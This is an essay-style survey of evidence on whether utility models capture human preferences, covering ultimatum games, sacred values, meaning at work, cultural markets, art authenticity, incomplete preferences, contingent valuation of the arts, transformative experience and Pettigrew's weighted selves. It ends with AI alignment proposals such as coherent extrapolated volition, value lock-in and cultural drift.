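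Students might be unusual, so a team of anthropologists and economists took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Early results appeared in 2001, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gives a fuller account. 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Quichua and the Machiguenga, in the Amazon, to 58 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. The smallest possible offer was not common in any of the societies.

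The people who received the offers sometimes behaved more as the selfish model predicts. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30 per cent or less. But the Hadza of Tanzania refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less.

A selfish player might still make a generous offer for fear of a refusal. To check this, Henrich and colleagues used the actual refusals to estimate which offer would have earned the most money. The average offer was higher than this in every group where they could make the estimate, though in several groups the gap was too small to be certain. Dislike of risk is a poor explanation, because it could account for the offers of the Shona in Zimbabwe only if they would accept four cents in place of an even chance of nine dollars. Pessimism about what strangers will accept is harder to rule out. But the three groups that played the dictator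 game, where nobody can refuse, still gave away between 20 and 32 per cent on average.

Two features of a society explained 47 per cent of the variation in average offers: how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating with non-relatives, and how involved they are in markets. A player's age, sex, wealth and schooling explained hardly any of it. The 47 per cent figure is based on very few societies, and on rankings that the fieldworkers made by standing in a line and swapping places until nobody needed to move. The result also doesn't show whether markets make people fairer or fair-minded people trade more. In a second round of games, which brought the total to 23 societies, offers were again higher where people were more involved in markets.

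Economists usually explain refusals by adding a dislike of inequality to the utility function. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player loses α points for each pound she ends up behind the other player, and β points for each pound she ends up ahead. If someone offers her £20 out of £100, accepting leaves her £60 behind and is worth 20 − 60α, so she refuses if α is more than a third, which is believable. But the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. Accepting £60 would leave a player £20 ahead and be worth 60 − 20β, so she would refuse only if β were more than 3, and with a β that high she would also burn her own money to avoid being richer than her neighbour.

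Melanesian gift-giving customs explain the refusals better. In Au and Gnau villages, accepting a large gift, even an unwanted one, creates a debt that the giver may call in at an awkward time or in an awkward form, such as political support.

Parallels of this kind are persuasive, but an anthropologist who has seen the results can look for a custom to match. The Orma of Kenya provide a better test. Orma households contribute to community projects, such as a school or a road, through a collection called the *harambee*, and richer households are expected to give more. When 24 Orma played a game in which each could put money into a common fund, they named it "the harambee game", and the wealthier players put in more. They saw no such likeness in the ultimatum game, and wealth made no difference to how they played it.

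The games refute selfish utility as a general account of people, but Henrich and colleagues do not think they refute utility maximisation. They argue that people learn norms such as "treat strangers equitably" from those around them, and that these norms become part of what people maximise. The Orma result also suggests that an economist cannot measure how much a person cares about fairness in one game and assume that the figure holds in the next, because the person may first decide what kind of occasion each game is.

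### Deals over sacred values

In almost any simple utility model, adding money to an offer makes it more attractive. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this on people with a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

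The researchers first looked for sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Among the settlers, 46 per cent said that no benefit to the Jewish people could justify giving up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 per cent rejected any such trade over both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. Around 80 per cent of the refugees rejected one over the right of return. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists. The other participants also opposed compromise, but did not say that no benefit could justify it.

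Each participant then responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, which the researchers assigned at random. In one of the experiments with settlers, these were:

- Basic: Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank to a Palestinian state and takes in no refugees.
- Sweetened: the same, and the United States pays Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years.
- Symbolic: the same as the basic deal, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

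Among non-absolutists, the sweetener reduced opposition to the deal, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, it increased anger and support for violence against the deal. In two of the six experiments, the researchers offered peace and prosperity instead of money, and this also backfired.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, roughly halving the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and reducing the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. Participants did not think the symbolic version was any more likely to bring peace, so better prospects for peace apparently did not explain the effect.

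The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence, so participants might behave differently if offered a real treaty. But because participants were randomly assigned to each version, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the pattern, which appeared on both sides of the conflict. In an essay for Library of Social Science (2018), Atran reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Those studies come from the same circle of researchers, so they extend the finding to other populations but don't independently confirm it.

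If a modeller scores the basic deal at −10 and the money at +2, the sweetened deal should score −8, but an absolutist reacts as though it scored about −12. The modeller can fix this by treating "conceding land" and "selling land" as different outcomes, much as Broome separated taking an apple from taking the last one. This is reasonable, because the participants evidently make that distinction themselves. But a mediator wanted the model to give the money a value that carries over from one deal to the next, and it no longer does.

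The experiments therefore count against selfish utility, and against any model that values the parts of a deal separately and adds them up. Scoring every compromise over a sacred value at minus infinity would not be enough either, because all three versions gave up the sacred thing and the absolutists still found some of them much worse than others.

### Lego figures and shredded paper

Models of the labour market usually treat work as an exchange of time and effort for pay. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, kept the task and the pay the same and varied whether the work seemed to have a point. They paid 40 male Harvard undergraduates to build 40-piece Lego figures, starting at two dollars for the first figure and paying 11 cents less for each one than for the one before. For half of the students, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. For the other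 half, the experimenter took each finished figure apart while the student built the next, then gave him the same pieces to use again.

The students who kept their figures on the desk built 10.6 on average, while the others built 7.2. The typical student in the first group stopped when the pay for the next figure was about $1.01, and the typical student in the second group stopped when it was $1.40.

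In another experiment, 104 students at MIT searched sheets of letters for pairs of adjacent s's. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet and five cents less for each sheet after that.

| What happened to a finished sheet | Students | Average sheets completed |
|---|---|---|
| The student had signed it, and the experimenter looked it over and filed it | 35 | 9.0 |
| The experimenter put it on a pile without looking | 35 | 6.8 |
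| The experimenter shredded it without looking | 34 | 6.3 |

A student who cared only about money should have done the most sheets when they were going to be shredded, since nobody could have checked his work. Having their work ignored discouraged people almost as much as seeing it destroyed.

Ariely and colleagues acknowledge that standard models can accommodate these results by counting meaning as one of the attractions of a job, like a pleasant office. But a fixed bonus for meaning would not fully explain them. Among the students whose figures stayed on the desk, those who built their first figure faster went on to build more, as expected, since each figure took them less time. Speed made no clear difference among the other students. Pointlessness therefore seems to have changed how people weighed time against money as well as how much they disliked the work, though the finding about speed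 is fragile, with 20 students in each group.

Related studies mostly agree. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) found in *The IKEA effect* that people valued things more if they had assembled them themselves, but that the effect faded if they took them apart again. In 2013, Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner ran a more independent test with about 2,500 online workers, who marked objects in medical images. Those told they were labelling tumour cells were more likely to take the job and did more of it. Those told that nobody would keep their results did as much work as those told nothing, but less carefully.

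These experiments count against a model in which workers care only about pay and effort. They involve meaning only in a minimal sense, a finished product or a glance from the person in charge, and the students knew that nobody needed the Lego figures. If such a small difference is worth about 40 cents a figure, an economist should hesitate to predict from pay alone whether a singer will leave her choir. But the experiments do not help predict what the choir means to her.

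### Songs with several histories

The students in these experiments worked alone, whereas people usually discover music through one another. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether the same songs would become hits if history were repeated. They built a website, the Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers.

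Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each belonged to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors in the worlds saw a list with the most popular songs at the top.

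In every world, downloads were more unequal than among people who saw no counts, and different worlds produced different hits. Both effects were stronger when the popular songs were listed first. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later reported that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people choosing alone, first in one world and 40th in another.

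Chance can produce such differences even if everybody has the same taste. Suppose two songs are equally good, and each visitor downloads one of them with probability proportional to one plus its downloads so far. The first visitor is equally likely to choose either. If she chooses song A, the second visitor chooses it with probability two-thirds, and if he does too, the third chooses it with probability three-quarters. After many thousands of visitors, song A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

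In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the second experiment with 2,930 new participants, nearly two-thirds of them aged 35 or over, and got similar results. In their view, people partly construct their preferences while choosing, drawing in part on other people's choices, whereas economists usually assume that preferences are stable.

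The evidence that popularity changes people's tastes is weaker than it first appears. Someone with settled tastes, faced with 48 unknown songs and half an hour to spare, would sensibly try the popular ones first. Coco Krumme and colleagues analysed the same data in 2012 and found roughly this pattern. The download counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. In a further experiment, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed some visitors false counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. Many of these songs did become popular, but the best songs gradually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. The recovery and the drop in downloads would be surprising if people had simply come to like whatever seemed popular.

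The Music Lab therefore provides little evidence against stable utility over a single visit to a website, though a year of repeated exposure to "Lockdown" might change listeners' tastes. It does show that forecasters cannot predict a culture from its members' tastes alone. Even with a perfect utility function for every visitor, an economist could not have predicted whether the band would finish first or fortieth, because that depended on who happened to arrive early.

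### Originals and copies

In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted *The Disciples at Emmaus*, which experts had admired as a Vermeer. The picture lost most of its value, although it looked the same as before. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments that used imaginary cases to find out why people care so much about originals.

Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes an experiment by Newman and Bloom in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them believed two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they gave the pictures similar values. The other half believed the second artist had copied the first, and they valued the first painting much more highly. Everyone knew there was only one of each painting, so rarity cannot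 explain the difference. Newman and Bloom think people value the creative act as well as the picture it produced.

In the other experiment, 256 people read about the making of either a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the artist had worked on it by hand than if he had relied on machines. The method made far less difference for furniture. Newman and Bloom suggest that people feel an artist's touch passes something of the artist into the work, as some fans feel a rock star's jacket holds something of the star.

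Other researchers dispute the mechanism. *The Mind in the Object* reports experiments in which people valued handmade objects more when the objects carried a symbolic meaning, but not when they were merely useful or attractive. In these experiments, neither touch, rarity nor creative performance could explain the difference. In Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People*, Newman and two colleagues propose that people think of an artwork's identity much as they think of a person's. A duplicate of a friend would not be the friend, even if nobody could tell them apart.

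The preference for originals also varies between cultures. In a follow-up study in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, 315 Americans and 294 Indians learned that an original was worth $10,000 and estimated the value of a duplicate. Being the original mattered more to the Americans for a painting, or for a sweater that had belonged to the participant's favourite celebrity. The two groups hardly differed on objects with no connection to a particular person, such as a moon rock.

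All these experiments have a weakness as tests of motives, because asking what a painting is worth invites people to guess its market price. Someone who would be just as happy with a good copy of a Vermeer on her wall still knows that the original would sell for far more. A better test would let people choose between an original and a copy to keep, with no chance of selling either.

If the estimates reflect what people want, they are evidence against Bentham's psychology and the simplest form of aesthetic hedonism, but not against utility functions, which can depend on who painted a picture, when and how. Newman and Bloom think such facts matter because of ordinary people's theories of what art is. People cared much less about how a craftsman had made a piece of furniture.

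### Letting a coin decide

Completeness, the axiom that a person can rank any two options, is difficult to test because a choice doesn't show whether the person had a preference or picked arbitrarily. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl got around this in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) by adding a third option. Participants faced a series of choices between a bet with unknown odds and a bet with known odds, which gradually improved. Each time, they could pick either bet or let a random device choose for them.

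Suppose a singer finds a bet with unknown odds exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of the same prize. If her preferences are complete, she should take the unknown bet when the alternative offers 35 per cent and refuse it when the alternative offers 45 per cent. She has a reason to let a randomising device decide only when the alternative offers 40 per cent. Many participants used the device across a whole range of odds, as they would if they had no preference between the bets in that range. But in some theories, people with complete preferences can still like randomising, because it protects them against the worst case when they don't know the odds.

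Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2023), let participants say directly that they could not rank two gambles. They based payments on the preferences they estimated from each person's answers, to give participants a reason to answer honestly. About 40 per cent said at least once that they could not rank a pair, though they rarely said so. This happened about as often when the odds were known as when they were not, which suggests that people were unsure of what they wanted, not only of what would happen. When participants had to choose anyway, their choices became less consistent. Counting such indirect signs, Nielsen and Rigotti estimate that up to 98 per cent of participants had some pairs they could not rank. That estimate is much less certain than the 40 per cent figure, since carelessness also produces inconsistent choices.

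These experiments are the most direct evidence against the assumption that people can rank all their options, though a modeller could represent the pairs they can't rank by using a set of utility functions instead of one. The experiments probably understate the problem for culture, because gambles for small sums of money are among the easiest things to compare. Someone who can't always rank those is unlikely to find it easier to rank a choir against a career.

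### What people would pay for a theatre they never visit

Governments that subsidise the arts need some idea of what people would give up for them. In a contingent valuation survey, an interviewer describes a theatre, explains what would happen to it without public money, and asks people what they would pay to prevent that. Throsby thought this method might miss some of the value of cultural goods, but it does count people who value a theatre without going to it. They may want the option of going one day, want it to be there for their grandchildren, or be proud that their country has one.

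Many researchers now ask each person a single yes-or-no question, such as whether she would vote to keep the theatre if it added £10 a year to her taxes, and vary the price at random. Suppose that in a large town 70 per cent of people say yes at £5, 50 per cent at £10, 30 per cent at £20 and 10 per cent at £40. A cautious analyst assumes that people would pay nothing above the highest price their group accepted:

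- The 30 per cent who would refuse even £5 count as zero.
- The 20 per cent between £5 and £10 count as £5, which adds £1 to the average.
- The 20 per cent between £10 and £20 count as £10, which adds £2.
- The 20 per cent between £20 and £40 count as £20, which adds £4.
- The 10 per cent who accept £40 count as £40, which adds another £4.

The average is therefore at least £11 a head, so an economist who adds up benefits would keep the theatre. But only half the town would vote for a tax of £10, so a referendum on a tax of £11 would probably fail, and the theatre would close. The survey doesn't establish whether the total benefit or the vote should decide.

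In one of the best-known studies of this kind, *The Willingness-to-Pay for the Royal Theatre in Copenhagen as a Public Good* (1997), Trine Bille Hansen surveyed people across Denmark about the theatre, which stages drama, opera and ballet. Most of them seldom or never went there. She found that Danes were willing to pay at least as much in total as the theatre received in subsidy, and that much of this came from people who did not use it. This counts strongly against a selfish model in which people value only the performances they attend. It is less clear that the Danes would actually have paid, because they were asked about a famous national institution and knew that no bill would follow, and people in such surveys tend to promise more than they later give.

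The British government has begun to build such values into its routine decisions. Its Culture and Heritage Capital programme treats buildings, collections and other cultural assets as capital that produces benefits over time. The programme aims to value those benefits by the rules in the Treasury's *Green Book*, which officials also use for roads and flood defences. Its framework, published in 2021, accepts contingent valuation, along with methods that infer values from people's spending or their reported wellbeing.

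In December 2024 the programme published estimates by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which put the health and wellbeing benefits of taking part in culture at about £8 billion a year, and at up to roughly £1,000 a year for each person. The consultants estimated how much healthier or happier people become by taking part and converted the gain into money, so their figures are closer to Bentham's utility than to the modern economist's. They would leave out a Dane who never goes to the theatre but would pay to keep it, whom Hansen's total includes. Their method also depends on separating the effect of culture from the tendency of healthy, prosperous people to go out more.

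### Answers that barely change with the quantity

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch raised a serious objection to contingent valuation in *Valuing public goods* (1992). They telephoned Vancouver residents and asked what they would pay for one of three things: a broad improvement in environmental services, including disaster preparedness; disaster preparedness alone; or only the part of disaster preparedness that supplied rescue equipment and trained staff. The median answers were $50, $50 and $25, so people offered as much for disaster preparedness as for the whole package that included it. People who were asked about the whole package first, and then how much of their money should go to rescue equipment and staff, gave a median of only $1 for them, compared with $25 from people who were asked about them first.

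Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, not for the equipment itself, and that a small cause provides nearly as much of that satisfaction as a large one. If this is right, a council that asks what residents would pay to save its choir will learn how warmly they feel about choirs. Households might offer the same £10 for one choir as for all twelve in the county, yet surveying them about each choir separately and adding up the answers would value the twelve at £120 a household.

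Economists reply that theory predicts some insensitivity. A second choir is worth less to someone who already has one, and money promised to the first can't go to the second. Critics of the Vancouver survey added that its descriptions were vague, so people may not have understood how the three options differed. In 1993 a panel of economists led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which advised the American government on damage from oil spills, concluded that careful surveys could be reliable enough to be useful. It recommended personal interviews, yes-or-no votes, reminders of what else people could buy, and a check that answers rise with the quantity on offer. Richard Carson, a defender of the method, reviewed more than thirty studies a few years later and reported that most of them passed such a check.

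Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman pointed out in 1994 that the scope test, which checks whether people would pay more for more of a good, is easy to pass. If people would pay £10 for one choir and £10.50 for twelve, their answers pass, even though they value the eleven extra choirs at less than 5p each. Diamond and Hausman proposed a stricter test, in which researchers ask one group what it would pay for the first choir, a second group what it would pay for the other eleven if it already had the first, and a third group what it would pay for all twelve. The first two amounts should add up to the third. Few surveys have attempted this, and the second group's question is difficult to word naturally.

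The evidence from Vancouver counts against stable utility more than any of the experiments with songs or Lego does, because nothing about the rescue equipment changed except its place in the conversation. People may still have settled preferences about culture. They may have a fairly definite view that the choir should survive but no view at all about its price, in which case they have to make up a number to answer the survey.

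### Refusing to name a price

In almost every survey of this kind, a few respondents refuse to name a price. They say that the theatre is priceless, that the government should pay, or that the question is offensive. Researchers call these answers protests, and how they handle them can change the result. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 would pay £10, 20 would pay nothing because they don't care, and 20 refuse to answer. The average is £7.50 if the researcher drops the refusals and £6 if she counts them as zero. Either way, she counts people who think the theatre is beyond price as valuing it no more than the average respondent does.

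The usual remedy is to ask people why they refused. Someone who dislikes taxes may value the theatre in the ordinary way and object only to how it would be paid for. Framing the question as a vote also reduces refusals, because voters are used to deciding whether a public service is worth its cost, and a vote doesn't feel like a sale. These methods work for many protests, but not for people like the absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues interviewed, who were offended partly by the offer of money itself. Dropping such people from the sample leaves an average that covers only those who were willing to trade.

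Refusals are more common when people are asked how much compensation they would accept for losing something than when they are asked what they would pay to keep it. The sums they name are also usually far higher. A singer may offer only £50 a year to keep the choir's church open, because that is all she can afford, yet refuse any sum to let it close. These two answers can be consistent. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that ordinary utility functions allow an enormous gap between the two figures when nothing else can replace what is lost. A council that asks only what residents would pay to keep their last choir could therefore record £10 each from people who would accept no amount of money for losing it.

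## How values and the arts have changed over time

When researchers survey households about what they would pay to keep their choir, the answers reflect preferences in that year only. But a mass composed in the 1560s has had about eighteen generations of listeners, who wanted different things from it. Its first congregations heard it as part of a service, while many people now buy tickets to hear it in a concert hall.

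### When music joined the fine arts

People have not always classed music with painting. In the Middle Ages, scholars taught music alongside arithmetic, geometry and astronomy, and grouped poetry with grammar and rhetoric. Painters were craftsmen, and in Florence they shared a guild with the apothecaries. The historian Paul Oskar Kristeller argued in *The Modern System of the Arts* (1951–52) that the modern idea of "art" emerged gradually and settled only in the eighteenth century. He called painting, sculpture, architecture, music and poetry the "irreducible nucleus" of the modern system.

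An essay from the Theopolis Institute quotes one of his examples. In 1690 the French writer Charles Perrault rejected the term "liberal arts" in favour of "fine arts", and described eight of them: eloquence, poetry, music, architecture, painting, sculpture, optics and mechanics. The list includes all five arts in the modern group, but also optics and mechanics, which are now considered sciences.

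Critics have since objected that eighteenth-century writers never agreed on a single system of the arts, and that Kristeller assembled one himself from differing lists. They also doubt that people needed such a system before they could think about beauty. Aristotle, for example, compared poetry with painting and music in the *Poetics*. Some philosophers accept much of this criticism but still think that the idea of art changed in an important way during the Enlightenment.

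That more modest claim is probably right, but it concerns what learned people wrote, and we can't infer from it what most people enjoyed. Villagers sang long before anyone had a theory of fine art. The new category gave people new things to want. A person could now hope to found a museum of art, to be an artist as opposed to a good craftsman, or to perform a mass as a great work outside a religious service. Stigler and Becker could treat the taste for music itself as constant, but, as with opera, nobody could have ranked a public concert against other options before someone invented it.

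### Daughters of immigrants

Preferences can also outlast the circumstances that formed them. In *Culture* (2009), the economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used the 1970 US census to study American-born women aged 30 to 40 whose parents came from abroad. For each woman, they looked up earlier figures from her parents' country for the share of women who worked and the average number of children.

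Fernández and Fogli studied women in the United States whose parents were immigrants. The women worked more if their parents came from countries where more women worked, and had more children if their parents came from countries with larger families. Both patterns remained after the researchers allowed for the women's education and their husbands' characteristics. Wages, laws and nurseries in Italy do not directly affect whether a woman in Ohio takes a job, so if Italian figures help to predict what she does, her parents probably brought some belief or preference with them. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also found stronger effects among ethnic groups that tended to live in the same neighbourhoods, as one would expect if children copy their neighbours as well as their parents.

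Victor Gay (2023) reproduced the main results of *Culture* on the original sample. But the results for work did not hold in other samples Gay drew from the same population, so the finding about children is more reliable. *Culture* also can't separate preferences from beliefs. A woman might stay at home because she likes it or because she thinks going out to work would harm her children. A utility model would put her liking for home in the utility function and her belief about harm in the probabilities.

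Economists can describe this kind of persistence fairly easily, because the women all had roughly the same options, including a job and another child, and differed in how much they wanted each. In Kristeller's history, the options themselves changed. The two records are compatible, since a singer may share her grandmother's views on family size and still spend Saturday evening at a kind of event her ancestors could not have imagined.

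### Choosing to become someone else

Neither record shows how one person comes to care about something new. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks the reader to imagine having a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say it is marvellous but that nobody can understand why until they have tried it. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and also changes what she cares about most. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

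Such choices create a problem for expected utility:

1. To compare two lives, a person needs to put a value on each.
2. The value of some lives depends largely on what they are like, which she can find out only by living them.
3. Living them will also change her core preferences, so even with full information she would not know which preferences to use.
4. If she wants to choose by what her life would be like, she therefore can't compare the options in the usual way.

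Entering a convent to sing the daily services might qualify, but joining an amateur choir rarely does, because anyone who dislikes it can leave after three weeks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies to Paul's argument. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who helped to bring up a much younger brother knows quite a lot about being a parent. Paul answers that parenthood is not transformative for such a person, because the transformation came earlier. This protects her argument but leaves open how many people know too little about parenthood for it to apply to them. Other philosophers imagine a mystery box that has delighted everybody who has looked inside, although none of them can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that a person who relies on other people's ratings is not choosing authentically,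 by values she has assigned herself.

Paul also wonders whether the bite itself twists the vampires' desires. If it does, a vampire would be equally enthusiastic whether he had discovered something wonderful or had merely lost the ability to object. His testimony therefore can't show whether his life has improved or the bite has only changed what he wants. Comparing utility functions can't settle this either, since the vampire's life ranks low on the human's function and high on the vampire's.

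### Learning to love music

Dracula's recruits become vampires mostly through his efforts, whereas people who learn to love music usually have to work at it themselves. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard considers someone who takes a class in music appreciation. The obvious reason to take the class is the value of classical music, but the student needs the class because she doesn't yet see that value.

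A student may attend music lectures partly to get a good grade or impress a friend, but those reasons wouldn't explain why she would be disappointed to finish with the grade and still be bored by Brahms. Callard calls her real reason "proleptic". The student acts on the best reason she has, knowing that it isn't quite the right one and expecting to understand the right one later. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard calls this process aspiration and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people acquire skills or habits that serve values they already have.

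Utility models handle self-cultivation well. A singer who loves polyphony and learns to read old notation is investing in something she already ranks highly. To cover aspiration, such as that of a student who takes a course hoping to come to love polyphony, a modeller could assign a high utility to "loving polyphony by next summer". That would predict that the student enrols, but also that she would happily swap the course for a pill that made her love polyphony overnight. She might refuse the pill because she wants to hear what is good about the music, not merely to like it. The modeller can add "by learning" to the description of the outcome, but must then find out from musicians what counts as learning.

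For Callard, the student improves if she comes to grasp a value that she had only dimly understood. This standard lies outside the student's utility function, and it applies only if there is a value to grasp. It is also hard for the student to apply to herself. A recruit to a cult may feel just as strongly that his present understanding is defective and that his teachers understand more. Critics have asked how much an aspirant really knows about her goal, and the answer matters because she could be in the same position as the recruit.

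### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tries to keep decisions that may change a person's values within expected utility theory. He treats a person as a kind of corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. He argues that she should decide using her present beliefs about what will happen and a weighted average of all her selves' utilities. Each self rates only the life the person would lead after a given choice, not the life she would have turned down.

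Suppose the singer is again deciding between the choir and the job, and that her past, present and future selves give ratings out of ten on a common scale. Her past self gave up years of evenings to train as a singer, and would have rated the choir 9 and the job 2. Her present self rates them 6 and 4. If she stays in the choir, her values will not change, and her future self will rate that life 6. If she takes the job, she will gradually come to care about promotion and lose interest in Byrd's music, and her future self will rate that life 9.

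| Weights on past, present and future selves | Choir | Job | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Choir |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | Job |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 6.6 | 5.6 | Choir |

If her past self has no weight, she should take the job when her present self's share is below 0.6 and stay in the choir when it is above 0.6. If her present and future selves have equal weights, she should stay in the choir whenever her past self's weight is above one-fifteenth. The choir, the job and her feelings are the same in every row, so the answer depends only on the weights.

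Pettigrew thinks that rationality places very few limits on these weights, but he offers some considerations for setting them. He thinks abandoned desires can count for something, although many philosophers hold that they should count for nothing. He compares a past self to a grandmother who worked long hours to pay for her family's education and hoped that her granddaughter would go to university. The granddaughter may reasonably let that hope influence her, and someone whose younger self made sacrifices may reasonably let that self's hopes influence them. He also suggests giving more weight to selves who share memories, beliefs or values with the present one. This would count against the job, because the self who enjoys it most has the least in common with the singer now. If she gave that self a weight of 0.3 and her present self 0.7, the job would score only 5.5.

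The common scale is a strong assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in 2022 that comparisons between one person's selves may not be meaningful, and that the method treats a future self as a third party when the difficulty is that the person deciding will become that self. The result can also depend on how finely outcomes are described. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. If the only outcomes are "adopt" and "don't adopt", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If the outcomes also specify whether the child turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and the parent's preferences shift as the evidence comes in, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, which for a Florentine in 1590 would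 have included opera, a form that did not yet exist.

The method also treats a gain in judgement like any other change. Pettigrew imagines that Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards, but that writing it would raise her standards until the book no longer met them. Suppose she rates writing it at 8 now and would rate it at 3 afterwards, while not writing it is worth 5 to her throughout. With equal weights, writing scores 5.5 and she should write the novel. But if writing made her an even better critic, so that she later rated the book at 1, it would score 4.5 and she should not write it. Most novelists would count the better judgement as a benefit of writing. Cheragh can count it too, if she values better judgement for itself, but averaging her ratings does not show that her judgement has improved.

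Later work on "nudges", small changes in how options are presented that steer people towards one of them, runs into the same difficulty. One proposed test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that the person may approve only because the nudge changed her values.

### What people would want if they knew more

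Some writers on AI want to apply a standard of improvement to all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act only where those improved wishes largely agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, anyone who wants to help Fred should give him box B.

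A utility model can easily represent Fred's case, because he wants the diamond all along and only his beliefs are wrong. Representing the wish to be a different sort of person requires something like Sen's ranking of preference rankings. Growing up together is even harder to represent, because it changes the utility functions themselves, and somebody has to decide who talks to whom, about what and for how long.

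Callard's distinction between self-cultivation and aspiration shows why this matters for art. A man could know every fact about counterpoint and still find it dull. To discover whether he would come to love it, the AI would have to choose a choir and simulate years of rehearsals with it. Depending on the choir, he might love Byrd or sea shanties after ten years. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the AI would then leave the matter alone. That seems sensible for musical taste, but the same rule might leave the AI with little to do in other areas. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), doubt that reflection would lead most people to the same correct view of what is best.

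*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) groups Yudkowsky's proposal with methods that treat one set of preferences as the correct one. Such a method can work well if its designers choose the right set, but that choice is a moral judgement they can't derive from the mathematics.

### Lock-in and drift

MacAskill, a philosopher, worries that one set of values might dominate before anyone knows whether it is good. *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defines value lock-in as an event after which a single set of values persists for an extremely long time. One of his examples is Confucianism, which the Han dynasty made its official doctrine and which shaped Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years. AI could make lock-in much firmer, because software can copy itself exactly and last indefinitely. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*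 (2025), he adds that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that an end to ageing would remove one of the main ways old values have lost influence.

People in a world with locked-in values might be perfectly content, because it would give them what they prefer, so the objection to it can't rest on their utility functions. MacAskill objects because earlier societies were badly wrong about slavery, among other things, and ours is probably wrong about something too. He wants a world in which many societies try different ways of living and better ideas win through open argument. He judges whether a change is an improvement mostly by how it came about, although the better speaker can also win a free debate.

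Part of his case does fit inside a utility model. If the singer thinks her successors will discover what is really worth singing, keeping their options open is valuable to her for the same reason that a trial season was. But if she thinks their tastes will merely be different, her present utility function gives her a reason to lock in her own tastes, perhaps by leaving the choir an endowment that it forfeits if it ever performs film songs. She can't determine from that function which view of the future is right.

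The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that cultures used to be numerous, small and often close to ruin, so those with harmful customs tended to disappear. Cultures are now few and large, and peace and wealth protect them from their mistakes. Their deepest norms keep changing, but little removes the bad changes. His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below the replacement level in most rich countries. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. If a sect started as 1 per cent of that population, averaged six children per woman and lost no members, it would be the majority after four generations.

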